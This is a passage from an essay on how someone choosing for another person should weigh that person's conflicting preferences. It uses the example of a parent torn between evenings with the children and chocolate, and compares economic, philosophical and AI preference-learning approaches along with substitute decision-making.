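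Much depends on whether a mood is part of the option or only a condition under which the parent chooses. Bernheim and Rangel test this by asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car would still be red, so its colour is part of the option. The parent's anger on Monday is only a condition of choosing, because it plays no part in a March evening that someone else arranges. The parent's mood on the March evening is part of the experience. Bernheim and Rangel treat such moods like hunger, and would describe an option by what the person gets in each mood. "The evening on good days and chocolate on bad ones" would then be a single option, which the parent might well choose in any mood, but it isn't available here.

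The rule becomes more decisive if the chooser ignores some of the person's choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which the person misunderstood the options because of a lapse of attention or memory, a bad forecast or a failure to learn from experience. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road. We can't tell from that choice whether the visitors want to be hit by a car.

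If anger makes the parent forecast the March evenings badly, the chooser could discard the 55 angry choices. The parent preferred the evening to the chocolate in all the remaining choices. But evidence on how parents remember time with their children suggests that calm parents forget the bad hours. If the chooser discarded the 45 calm choices for that reason, only choices favoring the chocolate would remain. The rule for combining preferences would add nothing, because the decision about which choices to discard would already determine the result.

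Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar dispute about people who change their minds between the day before a reward and the day itself. Some would trust the earlier choice because it is free of momentary temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. The same could be said of a parent in the middle of bedtime, who may be unfair to the children but knows what bedtime is like.

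Bernheim and Rangel also would not let the parent settle this by saying which of their own choices should count. That answer would be another choice, made in a particular mood, and giving it priority would require a reason. Frankfurt's higher-order desires raise the same problem one level up. Another proposal is to keep the coherent choices and ignore the isolated exceptions. This works when the exceptions really are isolated, but Bernheim and Rangel admit that all behaviour is coherent if one looks at a small enough part of it. The parent's choices may be coherent within both the good moments and the bad ones, so coherence alone doesn't show which to follow.

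### The closest consistent ranking

A chooser who needs an answer could instead look for the consistent ranking that fits the parent's choices best. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, do this with what they call the swaps index. For any ranking P, they count how many of the available options P places above the one the person chose. These are the options that would have to change places with the chosen one to make the choice consistent with P. They add up these numbers over all the choices and look for the ranking with the smallest total:

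I = min over P of Σ f(A, a) × |{x in A : x P a}|,

where f(A, a) is how often the person chose *a* from the set A, as a share of all their choices.

The table below gives the parent's totals, first when the chooser offers each pair of options 100 times, and then when the chooser also offers all three together 100 times. It assumes that the parent's five moments of aversion to chocolate come when they want the evening. It leaves out the three rankings that rank getting nothing above getting chocolate, which fit much worse.

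| Ranking, best first | Swaps, pairs only | Swaps, pairs and all three |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate, nothing, evening | 95 | 185 |
| Chocolate, evening, nothing | 105 | 150 |
| Evening, chocolate, nothing | 115 | 170 |

The chocolate ranks first in both cases. The evening ranks below the option of nothing if the chooser offers only pairs, and above it if the chooser also offers all three together. The parent's attitudes are the same in both columns, so a chooser shouldn't read much into the evening's rank.

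Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds a person's true ranking whenever the person chooses the better of any two options more often than the worse. Any wrong ranking has two adjacent options in the wrong order. Swapping them changes the count that the method minimizes only for choices in which the person took one while the other was available. Since the person took the better one more often, the swap lowers the count. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking. The condition holds for random utility models with independent, identically distributed errors, and for models in which people occasionally pick the wrong option by accident.

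The theorem assumes that people choose better options more often, which is the point in question. This assumption fails for the parent if the averages give the true ranking, because the parent then takes the better option less often. Lu and Netzer, who extended the result to ordinary consumer choices, found that some models of interest meet the corresponding condition and others violate it. Apesteguia and Ballester themselves mention an important exception. In some models, people choose only among the options that come to mind, so they may seldom choose a good option because they seldom think of it. This could describe a parent who is too angry to consider the evening at all.

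When the chooser has information beyond the choices, a weighted version of the index can give different weights to swaps between different pairs of options. In the good moments the evening leads the chocolate by at least 8, and in the bad ones it trails by at most 6. With these gaps as weights, the total is at least 45 × 8 = 360 for putting the chocolate first and at most 55 × 6 = 330 for putting the evening first, so the evening wins because its total is lower. But the weights come from the strengths in the table, which someone who saw only the choices would not have.

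The smallest total also indicates how far to trust the ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester advise caution about a person's true welfare when this total is high. For the choice between the evening and the chocolate alone, the best ranking conflicts with 45 per cent of the parent's choices, and the maximum possible is 50 per cent.

The swaps index can also contradict Bernheim and Rangel's rule. In an example from the paper that proposes the index, restated here with drinks, someone nearly always takes coffee over tea and tea over water. On the one occasion when only coffee and water were available, they took water, and on the one occasion when all three were available, they took tea. Since this person never took coffee when water was available, Bernheim and Rangel's rule puts water above coffee. The swaps index puts coffee above water because it gives more weight to the many choices involving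 tea.

In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav describes a related method, which draws an arrow from each option to any option the person ranks below it, then adds or deletes as few arrows as possible to get a consistent ranking. If the chooser draws an arrow for every preference the parent ever shows, there are arrows in both directions between every pair of the three options. All six possible rankings then take the same number of changes to reach, and the method can't choose between them because the arrows record neither strength nor frequency.

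### Learning from people who don't waver

In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck study choices that change with seemingly irrelevant features of the situation, such as whether an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan by default. They assume that people who choose the same option whatever the default really prefer it, and they try to use those people's choices to infer what the others prefer.

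The same method could apply to a group of parents. Suppose a researcher offers 100 parents the evening or the chocolate, once on a good day and once on a bad day. On the good day 60 take the evening, and on the bad day 30 do. If nobody takes the evening only on the bad day, then 30 parents always take the evening, 40 always take the chocolate and 30 switch. Of the 70 who don't switch, 30 prefer the evening, or about 43 per cent.

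These numbers do not show what the other 30 prefer. If all of them really prefer the evening, then 60 per cent of the whole group do, and if none of them does, only 30 per cent do. Goldin and Reck point out that to say more, the researcher has to know how people's preferences are related to their tendency to switch. The parent in our example is one of those who switch. Such parents may be more tired than the others, or have more difficult children, or care so much that everything the children do affects them. In each of these cases, the steady parents are not a good guide to what the others prefer.

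The method also requires that mood, like a pension default, affect the choice but not the value of what is chosen. This is plausible when a parent in a bad mood on Monday is choosing about an evening in March. It is less plausible for a parent who is nearly always exhausted, since they will probably be exhausted in March too.

### Adding up strengths

Adding up the values in the table gives the evening 230 and the chocolate 185. A small change in any of three numbers would reverse this. The chocolate wins if the bad moments are worth about −4.8 or less instead of −4, if the good moments are worth less than +9 instead of +10, or if there are 41 good moments instead of 45. No chooser could measure a parent's feelings that precisely.

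The case for the evening therefore shouldn't depend on this sum. If the parent's bad moments were a little worse, the chooser would have to conclude that the chocolate is better, even though the children's place in the parent's life would be the same.

The sum requires several assumptions. All the moments must be measured on one scale, and nobody has found a principled basis for such a scale. Each moment must count equally, and their order must not matter, so that a quarrel followed by a reconciliation is worth the same as the reverse. The chooser must also treat the parent's attitude to an offer as a measure of how good the offer would be for the parent. Bernheim argues that treating welfare as directly measurable raises serious conceptual difficulties.

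One could also add up strengths but penalise inconsistency. *Full toy model for preference learning* gives an example of such a rule. It demonstrates Armstrong's method with an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs from red cubes. The robot's answer to the same question varies slightly with the wording, so each of its preferences has an average strength and a standard deviation. One optional rule subtracts the standard deviation from each preference's strength before combining the preferences.

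Subtracting the standard deviation from a preference's average strength is sensible if the variation comes from the wording of the questions. Applied to the parent's moods, this penalty lowers the chocolate's average from 1.85 to about 1.2, and the evening's from 2.3, with a standard deviation of about 7, to −4.7. The model doesn't allow negative strengths, so the parent's preference for the evening would disappear. In the model, the penalty applies only if the robot itself wants uncertain preferences to count for less. A chooser should likewise ask whether the parent wants their changeable preferences to count for less, and most parents would not want this for their feelings about their children.

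### Judging a life as a whole

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes two ways of judging how well someone's life goes by whether their desires are satisfied. Summative theories add up satisfied desires and subtract unsatisfied ones, giving more weight to stronger desires. Global theories count only desires about the person's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole.

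Parfit's main argument against summative theories uses a case of addiction. Someone offers to make you addicted to a drug. Every morning you will wake up with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you left it unsatisfied. On a summative theory, your life would go better because it would contain thousands of strong desires, nearly all satisfied. Most people would still refuse, even if the drug cost nothing and did no other harm.

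A chooser who only added up strengths could use the same trick on the parent by giving them a craving for the chocolate. If the craving raised the chocolate's good moments from +2 to +5, the chocolate would total 475 − 5 = 470 and easily beat the evening. The craving would be strong and steady, but it is hard to believe that giving it to the parent would be a favour.

Parfit also imagines a choice between fifty years of extremely high quality and an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living. The second life is better on a summative theory if it lasts long enough, but the first can be better on a global theory, because someone comparing the two lives as wholes may prefer it. Similarly, enough chocolate would outweigh the children in a sum, but a parent who compared the two lives would readily choose the one with the children.

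The chooser's offer covers a year, which the parent can consider as a whole. The chooser could therefore ask whether the parent would rather have a year of weekly evenings with the children, including the sulking and the late bedtimes, or a year of weekly boxes of chocolate. To answer, the parent has to consider the bad evenings as well as the good ones. The answer will depend partly on how much time the parent already spends with the children, as it should.

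The parent still has to answer the question at a particular moment, and a furious parent may say that they would rather have the chocolate all year. This should happen less often than refusing the evening, because the question is about the whole year, but it could still happen. If the parent's answers keep changing, the chooser again has conflicting preferences to deal with, though they are now about the whole year, which is the right thing to ask about.

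The choice may also change the parent's preferences. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) asks what it is prudent to do when our actions will affect what we later want. Suppose that after a year of evenings the parent would rate that year at 8 and the year of chocolate at 3. After a year of chocolate, having grown used to seeing less of the children, the parent would rate the year of evenings at 4 and the year of chocolate at 5. Either way the parent would prefer the year they had, so asking them afterwards can't settle which was better.

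One could compare how glad the parent would be after each choice. The parent who had the evenings prefers them by 5 points, and the parent who had the chocolate prefers it by only 1. But this again requires a common scale, now between two people the parent might become. It would also favour whatever makes people most attached to what they have, such as an addiction. That is a reason to give some weight to what the parent wants before the year begins.

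### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong's method for AI systems combines several kinds of preference, starting from the judgments in people's internal models. To find more of these judgments, he would ask people brief questions that disturb their state of mind as little as possible. Someone using this method to choose for the parent would not show them an hour of baby videos before asking about the evening. Armstrong would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because people have little experience of them. The parent's readiness to give up chocolate for life to save a child would therefore count for less than one might expect.

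The next step is to put the preferences on a common scale, multiply each by a weight for its strength and add them up. Suppose the chooser rescales the parent's attitudes so that the distance from worst to best is 1 for each offer. That distance was 14 points for the evening and 3 for the chocolate, so the averages become 2.3/14 = 0.16 and 1.85/3 = 0.62, which puts the chocolate far ahead. The evening wins only if its weight is at least 3.8 times the chocolate's. Weights of 14 and 3 would restore the original averages and put the evening slightly ahead. Because rescaling removes the differences in strength, the outcome depends on how the chooser sets the weights.

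Meta-preferences then adjust the weights. In the table, the evening's total is 230: 450 points for the children's company minus 220 for the wish to be left alone. A parent who wants to be less ruled by temper might want that wish to count for half as much, which would raise the total to 340. A parent who thinks they have neglected their own needs for years might want it to count for a quarter more, which would lower the total to 175, and the chocolate would win. Armstrong notes in the Future of Life Institute interview that his method does not favour long-term preferences over short-term ones by default, but that many people's meta-preferences do, which would shift the balance.

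Armstrong does not let a meta-preference win automatically, which is an improvement on always letting higher-level preferences override lower ones. A vague wish to live up to some standard need not override a strong attachment to a particular person. The guilty parent who wishes they never wanted time alone could still get some if their need for it was stronger than their guilt.

In the interview, Armstrong distinguishes preferences about the world from preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true. He regards identity preferences as more fragile and, rather than simply adding them up, combines them so that the person does not lose too much on any of them. One way to do this is to judge an option mostly by the identity preference it satisfies least.

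The choice of rule can change the verdict. Suppose the parent wants to be an attentive parent and also to have a life of their own. With invented scores, the evenings satisfy these wishes to degrees 0.8 and 0.4, and the chocolate, which leaves the evening free, satisfies them to degrees 0.5 and 0.6. Adding the scores favors the evenings, 1.2 to 1.1, but comparing the lowest scores favors the chocolate, 0.5 to 0.4. So a chooser would have to decide whether wanting to be an attentive parent is a preference about the parent or about the children, which most parents would find an odd question.

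Armstrong acknowledges this freedom. He wants an adequate result rather than an ideal one, and he says the whole approach would have gone wrong if small changes in the method could lead to disaster. A year of chocolate isn't a disaster, so his test can show that a method is safe without showing that it gives this parent what they want.

### Liking, wanting and approving

Another proposal for AI systems separates three kinds of preference, drawing on work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from a thing. Wanting is what moves them to act. Approving is judging that something fits their goals or the kind of person they see themselves as. A person can have any combination of the three. Addicts may want a drug they no longer like, and people often like and approve of a hobby but can't bring themselves to start. The proposal gives eating chocolate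 as an example of something people like and want without approving of it.

An AI system would estimate liking from people's faces or questionnaire answers, wanting from their choices, and approving from what they say. The proposal includes several ways for the system to combine these three scores. The invented scores below, out of 100, are for a parent who is trying to eat less sugar.

| | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Average | Sum of squared shortfalls from 100 |
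|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly evening with the children | 55 | 45 | 90 | 63 | 5,150 |
| Weekly box of chocolate | 85 | 95 | 20 | 67 | 6,650 |

The chocolate has the higher average. The last column penalises an option for being very low on any one score. The evening does better there because the chocolate falls 80 points short on approval, while the evening is never more than 55 short on any score. Another method lets a low approval score rule out an option, as a constitution restricts what a passing majority can do. If the chooser excludes anything with an approval score below 30, for example, only the evening remains.

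The veto helps only because this parent disapproves of chocolate. If a parent who is happy to eat sweets gives the chocolate 60 for approval, neither option is excluded, and the chocolate wins on both the average and the squared shortfalls. The original problem was that the children mattered more, not that the parent thought chocolate was harmful. Because a veto only excludes options, it doesn't reflect the parent's greater approval of one acceptable option over another.

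A chooser could go by approval alone, which would give the evening to both of these parents. But guilt can distort approval more easily than the other two scores. A parent who believes that good parents never need a rest may approve of every extra evening until they collapse. The chooser would at least see from the other two scores that something was wrong.

### Strength against muddle

Yudkowsky's original essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), comes close to describing the parent's problem. It uses "muddle" to mean self-contradiction and inconsistency in what a person wants. When Yudkowsky lets a minority's strong preference counterbalance a majority's weak one, he also supposes that the minority's preference is unmuddled and the majority's is muddled.

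In that comparison, the stronger preference is also the more consistent one. The parent's preference for the evening, however, is strong but muddled, while the preference for the chocolate is weak but unmuddled. The essay treats strength and consistency as matters of degree but gives no rule for weighing one against the other, so a chooser can't derive an answer from it.

Yudkowsky's first step, asking what people would want if they knew more, may matter more for the parent than weighing muddle against strength. Some of the muddle would disappear if the parent knew, for example, that the children sulk mainly when they are hungry. Only the muddle that remained would have to be weighed, such as the part that comes from bedtime being tiring however much the parent knows.

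### The verdicts

A chooser should decide by checking whether the assumption behind each verdict in this table is true of the parent. Counting the verdicts would repeat the mistake of the majority rule.

| Rule | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of moments | Chocolate, 55 to 45 | Every moment mattering equally, and when the chooser asks |
| Choices never reversed | None | Which choices the chooser discards as mistaken |
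| Closest ranking by swaps | Chocolate | People choosing what is better for them more often |
| Closest ranking by weighted swaps | Evening | Costs taken from outside the choices |
| Fewest arrows changed | None, six rankings tie | Ignoring both strength and frequency |
| Learning from consistent choosers | None for this parent | Whether parents who switch resemble those who don't |
| Sum of strengths | Evening, 230 to 185 | A common scale, and bad moments no worse than about −4.8 |
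| Sum with a penalty for variation | Chocolate | Treating moods as errors of measurement |
| Preference about the year as a whole | Evening, if the parent sees little of the children | The answer staying the same across moods |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Either | The weights, and which preferences concern identity |
| Average of liking, wanting and approving | Chocolate | All three counting equally |
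| Veto for approval | Evening, if the parent disapproves of chocolate | Approval being free of guilt and self-deception |
| Strength against muddle | None | How much inconsistency should reduce a preference's weight |

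## When should the stronger preference not prevail?

The rules that give the parent the evening mostly rely on the principle that a stronger preference should win when it conflicts with a steadier one. But some people have overwhelming urges they would be glad to lose, or old attachments they are gradually giving up. In such cases the principle seems to favour the wrong preference.

### A rare and overwhelming craving

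Imagine a woman who stopped using heroin two years ago. She nearly always wants to stay off it, though mildly and without much thought. Now and then, when she passes the street where she used to buy it, she wants it more than anything else. Suppose she favours staying clean in 97 moments out of 100, at a felt intensity of +1 each, and favours the drug in the other 3, at +50 each. The intensities add up to 150 for the drug and 97 for staying clean, but counting moments favours staying clean by 97 to 3. Counting moments is the right method for her, though it seemed wrong for the parent.

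A defender of the principle can reply that we should measure a preference's strength by what the person sacrifices for it. The defender then needs a reason to trust the addict's sacrifices for staying clean more than her sacrifices for the drug, because, like the smoker who would pay for a cure, she makes sacrifices for both preferences. She has given up most of her old friends to stay clean, but in the middle of a craving she might hand over her wedding ring for the drug.

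Brain research provides part of that reason. Kent Berridge, whose work is the basis for the distinction between liking and wanting, studied the faces of rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, yet they still licked their lips at sugar. Electrically stimulating part of the hypothalamus made rats eat greedily without showing more signs of pleasure, and sometimes with more signs of disgust.

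Terry Robinson and Berridge argued in *The Neural Basis of Drug Craving* (1993) that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for wanting oversensitive to the drug and to anything associated with it. This can last long after the person stops, even if the drug gives them no more pleasure than before. Richard Lamb and colleagues had found something similar in a small experiment in 1991. Former heroin users pressed a lever for a dose of morphine so low that they reported no effect from it, but they would not keep pressing for a placebo.

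A person can therefore want something more strongly without it being worth more to them. The principle holds only if "strength" means how much the person stands to gain or lose by their own standards. What someone offers for a thing during a craving is poor evidence of this, because the craving itself produces the offer.

This reply could make the principle empty. If a chooser may dismiss any inconvenient desire as mere pull, "the stronger preference should win" means only that the right one should. The chooser needs signs that do not depend on which preference they hope will win. They can ask whether the person enjoys or values the thing once they have it, whether the desire lasts when nothing is prompting it, and whether the person tries to get rid of it. The woman tries to avoid her desire by taking a longer way home, away from that street. The parent enjoys the good evenings and misses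 the children when they are away. But the parent's wish for an hour alone also passes these tests, since a tired parent enjoys the hour and doesn't want to stop valuing rest, so the chooser can't dismiss what the parent wants in the bad moments as a craving.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are generally sceptical about dividing people into a rational part and an impulsive part, but they make some exception for addiction. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they find models in which a far-sighted system competes with a short-sighted or automatic one "perhaps reasonable" for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, and for former users who deliberately avoid things that might make them relapse. In both examples, the person's efforts show which desire they are fighting.

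Much of Berridge's evidence comes from rats, and many people who use drugs enjoy them or take them to escape withdrawal. These people want the drug and also like its effects, so the case against following their craving has to rest on the harm the drug does and on their own wish to stop. An unmet craving is also painful. A chooser should count that pain and try to relieve it, for instance through treatment, but should not treat it as a reason to supply heroin.

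### When wavering is the start of a change

A parent who wants the evenings less often than before may be having a bad winter, or may be losing the preference. If the preference is fading, a chooser who still gives it its old strength is choosing for the parent as they used to be.

Regret about parenthood shows how hard this is to judge. Donath's interviews showed that such regret can be lasting and considered, but she interviewed 23 mothers, too few to show how common it is. When YouGov asked British parents in 2021, about 8 per cent said they regretted having children, and another 6 per cent said they once had but no longer did. Roughly two in five of those who had ever regretted it had therefore stopped. People may misremember how they used to feel, and a single survey can't follow anyone over time. Still, the answers suggest that even what parents call regret, which sounds more settled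 than a mood, often passes.

In two surveys of Polish parents that Konrad Piotrowski published in 2021, about 11 to 14 per cent regretted parenthood. Regret was more common among parents who reported burnout or strained finances. The surveys can't show which came first, but some of the regret may be exhaustion that rest or money would relieve.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, including having a child, change what people care about in ways they could not have foreseen. If she is right, a new preference may be a real change and not a mistake about the old one, even if the person can't point to a fact that changed their mind. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Big Decisions* (2006), describes people who drift into a different life by small steps without ever deciding to. A parent might start by missing one Thursday for work, and two years later find that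 Thursdays no longer matter to them. Early in such a drift, their wavering would look just like a run of bad moods.

The total in the table of 100 moments can't reveal a drift, because the order of the moments doesn't affect it. Suppose that 40 of the 45 good moments fell in the first half of the period and only 5 in the second. The total is still 230, but the halves are very different:

first half: 40 × 10 − 10 × 4 = 360

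second half: 5 × 10 − 45 × 4 = −130

The second half looks like the better guide to the coming year. A split this lopsided would be almost impossible if good and bad moments came in random order, but they don't. A child's illness or a hard month at work could produce the same two halves, and a chooser who looked only at recent moments would mistake every difficult month for a change of mind.

A better test is what happens when the difficulty ends. After a holiday or a few nights of proper sleep, a mood should lift and the wish for the evenings should return at about its old strength. The good moments therefore deserve as much attention as the bad ones. If they become rarer but still reach +10, the parent probably has more to be upset about. If they sink to +3 even on easy days, the preference itself is weakening. A parent whose preference has changed also tends to stop asking about school,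 make summer plans without the children, and feel no need to repair anything after a cold week.

Depression can also produce most of these signs. It can last for months, dull the good moments and take away interest in everything. A loss of interest only in the children is therefore better evidence of a change in preference than a general loss of interest in life. Whether the loss lasts after the person recovers from the depression would be better evidence still.

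If the parent has really changed, the preference for the evenings is no longer the stronger one, so the case does not refute the principle that the stronger preference should prevail. A chooser who still treated it as stronger would be relying on an old measurement. The children may still need the parent at home on Thursdays, but that reason is based on their interests and holds whatever the parent now wants.

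### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, and his conscience troubles him because he has grown up believing that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him is stealing. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it. He lets them believe there is smallpox on the raft, so they keep away. Afterwards he decides he was too weak to do right.

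Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), reads the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck's principles are all on one side, and only his feeling for Jim is on the other. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who admitted that mass murder was hard on those who carried it out but thought they should overcome their feelings. Bennett thinks people should check their principles against their sympathies, because either can be wrong. He doesn't conclude that sympathy should always win.

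Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that he does the right thing for the right reason, because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being even though he could not put it that way. She makes a similar point about a person's own good with the example of Emily, a student who has always thought she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, Emily feels restless and sad, for reasons that do count against her being there. She leaves, thinking she is being irrational. Arpaly argues that Emily may be acting more rationally than if she had followed her judgement and stayed.

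A chooser who asked Huck or Emily which desire they endorsed would get the wrong answer, but one who asked which desire was stronger might not. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, then tears it up and says, "All right, then, I'll go to hell." He believes he is giving up salvation for Jim, so if we measure a preference by what someone will sacrifice for it, his attachment to Jim is about as strong as a preference can be. His case counts against trusting endorsement and supports looking at what people are willing to lose.

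The hard case for the principle is Huck's opposite, someone who would sacrifice a great deal for a mistaken ideal. Suppose a mother shares the guilty parent's belief that good parents never need time away. She gives up her friends, her choir and most of her sleep for it, and only occasionally feels a half-ashamed wish to go out and sing. She sacrifices more for the ideal than for the wish, holds it more consistently and endorses it more. Yet the wish may be a response to something real, as Emily's restlessness was.

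If the mother's ideal rests on a factual mistake, such as a belief that an evening with a babysitter would harm the children, the chooser can correct it and ask her again. Huck's mistake was moral, and no fact would have corrected it. The mother may likewise know that the children would be fine and still think it wrong to go. In that case, a chooser who picks choir for her has to rely on their own view of what mothers owe their children. They may be right, but they can no longer claim to be simply following her preferences. The least presumptuous course is to tell her about the doubt and let her think about it, since she can examine her own reluctant wish.

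### Wanting to follow a whim

Some people like to decide at the last minute. They choose a film outside the cinema, or get off the bus early because a street looks interesting. If someone choosing for them always overrules these passing tastes in favour of what matters more to them in general, each decision may be defensible, but the life as a whole would not be theirs.

In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and his co-authors discuss spontaneity through the example of Joe. Joe cares about his health and appearance but also values small pleasures, such as a cream cake when he is hungry. He thinks resoluteness is a virtue, but also that a person can be too much a slave to earlier resolutions. In a cafeteria, he has to decide whether this is an occasion for keeping his resolution or for having the cake. Knowing that health matters more to him than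 cake does not settle this, because he never meant to give up every small pleasure for his health.

The principle can accommodate Joe by counting his wish to be spontaneous as a preference in its own right. This standing preference may be strong even though each whim it protects is weak. Suppose a whim is worth 1 to him, overruling it would bring 2 in better health, and being free to follow it is worth another 3. The chooser should then let him have the cake.

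But the chooser can't give the parent this freedom by guessing the whim correctly. If a friend predicts that the parent will fancy liquorice and has it delivered, the parent gets the liquorice without having chosen it. Someone who values following their whims loses something with a fixed year of anything, whether chocolate or evenings, and the table doesn't include that loss.

Most people also limit where they want to be spontaneous. A parent may love changing their mind about dinner but be ashamed of changing it about collecting a child from school. The children will have been looking forward to Thursday, and few parents want to be free to disappoint them on a whim. So the parent's preference for spontaneity gives a chooser reason to leave their desserts alone, but much less reason to treat a sudden wish to skip the evening as one of the whims they value.

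### Whether anyone may correct a person's preferences

In all these cases the chooser treats some of the person's preferences as mistakes and discards them. Many behavioural economists do the same when people's choices conflict. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and treat that choice as the person's own standard of what is good for them. Hausman, who defends the practice in some cases, calls it preference purification.

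Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that behavioural welfare economics assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. They accept that nobody believes this literally, but say that economists proceed as if it were true and offer no psychological evidence for it. In one experiment they cite, students who already owned a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

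Even perfect reasoning may not settle such questions. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* introduces SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. In the cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake. But suppose that what he cares about doesn't determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. He then has no reason to rank either food above the other, and he still feels Joe's inclination towards the one at the front. He breaks no rule of reasoning by following it, so his choices may depend on the display just as Joe's do. If he had to settle on a single ranking, he might only be able to choose one arbitrarily, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

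The objection casts doubt on the idea that the parent's calm moments reveal what they really want. In reply to the critics, Hausman describes someone who cares about her health and regrets her occasional sugar binges. He thinks health obviously matters more to her, and that we can say so without assuming an inner agent. Infante and colleagues return to Joe, who regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but would have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake. Asking him which situation brings out his true self fails for the same reason as asking the parent which of their choices should count. Similarly, a parent looking at a sleeping child regrets having shouted, but on a fourth night without a break, the same parent regrets having agreed to the evening.

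Adding up the strengths in the table largely avoids this objection, because it treats none of the 100 moments as a mistake. It requires a common scale for the moments, but not the assumption that a rational agent lies behind them. The objection applies more strongly to a chooser who ignores the angry moments.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2022) offers a way to purify a person's preferences without assuming that she has an inner agent or that the purified preferences already exist in her mind. Suppose she intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes that the choice is up to her. If she still intends to take the cake, her attitudes are inconsistent. Her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones.

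Beck recognises two difficulties. It is not obvious why the preferences of a hypothetical, more coherent person should be a guide to the actual person's welfare. There may also be several equally close ways to make someone coherent. A parent who intends to stay close to the children, believes that this requires the Thursday evenings, and intends to skip them should change something. They could go after all, or they could drop the belief, which few parents would hold about any particular evening anyway.

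Another reply is to start from what someone cares about now and reason carefully from there. Sugden, answering critics of his book *The Community of Advantage* in 2021, doubts that this is reliable either, because people's sense of what matters in life may change with circumstances as much as their choice of snack does. But he accepts that a chooser may sometimes correct the kind of mistake that Bernheim and Rangel would exclude, such as misremembering what is on offer. A parent makes this kind of mistake if they turn down the evening because they have confused it with the school committee meeting, but usually not if they turn it down in anger.

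The remaining objection is paternalism. A chooser may be right about which preference is deeper and still have no right to impose it. Infante and his co-authors give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate for the child's good. The child isn't mistaken in wanting chocolate, which is pleasant, and the parent is openly overruling the child. Someone who overrules an adult and says that this is what the adult "really" wants is doing much the same thing, but less openly.

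Sugden argues that people must recognise an error as their own before they can accept a policy meant to correct it as serving their interests. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses stand out. But car buyers may not agree that they neglect fuel costs, and if they don't, the argument for correcting them on their own behalf fails. Sugden also denies that acting on changeable preferences shows a lack of autonomy, which he understands as a person's sense of being in control of what they do. He concedes, though, that he says little in his book about people who acknowledge their self-control problems, and that he may have been too quick to assume there are few of them.

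The parent may be one of them. If they say on Sunday, "I always cancel when I'm cross, and I'm always sorry," they have recognised the error. A friend may then remind them of it on Thursday, and even argue. But if the parent has listened and still wants the chocolate, the friend should let them have it. The strength of the other preference is a reason for the friend to speak up, but it doesn't entitle the friend to overrule a competent adult when only one evening is at stake.

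The case is different when someone can't decide, because there may be no present choice to respect and somebody has to act. The law has its own tests for whether a person can decide. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* discusses a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The paper would allow the doctor to smooth these answers into a consistent set, much as an economist who needs one address per worker picks one for people with two homes. Its only condition is that the doctor not claim to have discovered preferences the patient had all along.

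Beck worries that whoever smooths out a patient's inconsistent answers imposes their own standards, so the result may no longer be good evidence of what would benefit the patient. This worry is serious if the doctor smooths the answers to suit a favourite theory of choice, but less so if the doctor starts from what the patient made sacrifices for and kept returning to. A daughter deciding for her unconscious father can say that a treatment best fits how he lived, while admitting that he would have chosen differently on some days.

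## How can someone who chooses for another find and follow the deeper preference?

A daughter deciding for her unconscious father usually works from memory and perhaps some instructions he left. Doctors and lawyers have two standards for such decisions. She can try to reconstruct what her father would choose if he could, which is called substituted judgement, or work out what would be good for him, which is called the best interests standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual order of priority. She follows his written instructions if there are any, reconstructs his choice if there are none, and uses his best interests only if she knows too little about him to do that.

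Substituted judgement comes first because it continues to respect a person's autonomy after they can no longer decide. Phillips (2014) considers a patient who gradually loses the ability to make decisions because of Alzheimer's disease. It would be odd for doctors to defer to the patient one day and disregard everything the patient values the next.

The two standards often lead to the same choice because what is good for someone depends largely on what they care about. Choosers have traditionally judged best interests by asking what a reasonable person would want, such as freedom from pain. But a child who can't compare two treatments may still love dancing, and a chooser who ignored this would serve the child's interests badly. The standards lead to different choices when someone values a thing that would destroy much else they value, because the best interests standard lets the chooser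 protect the rest.

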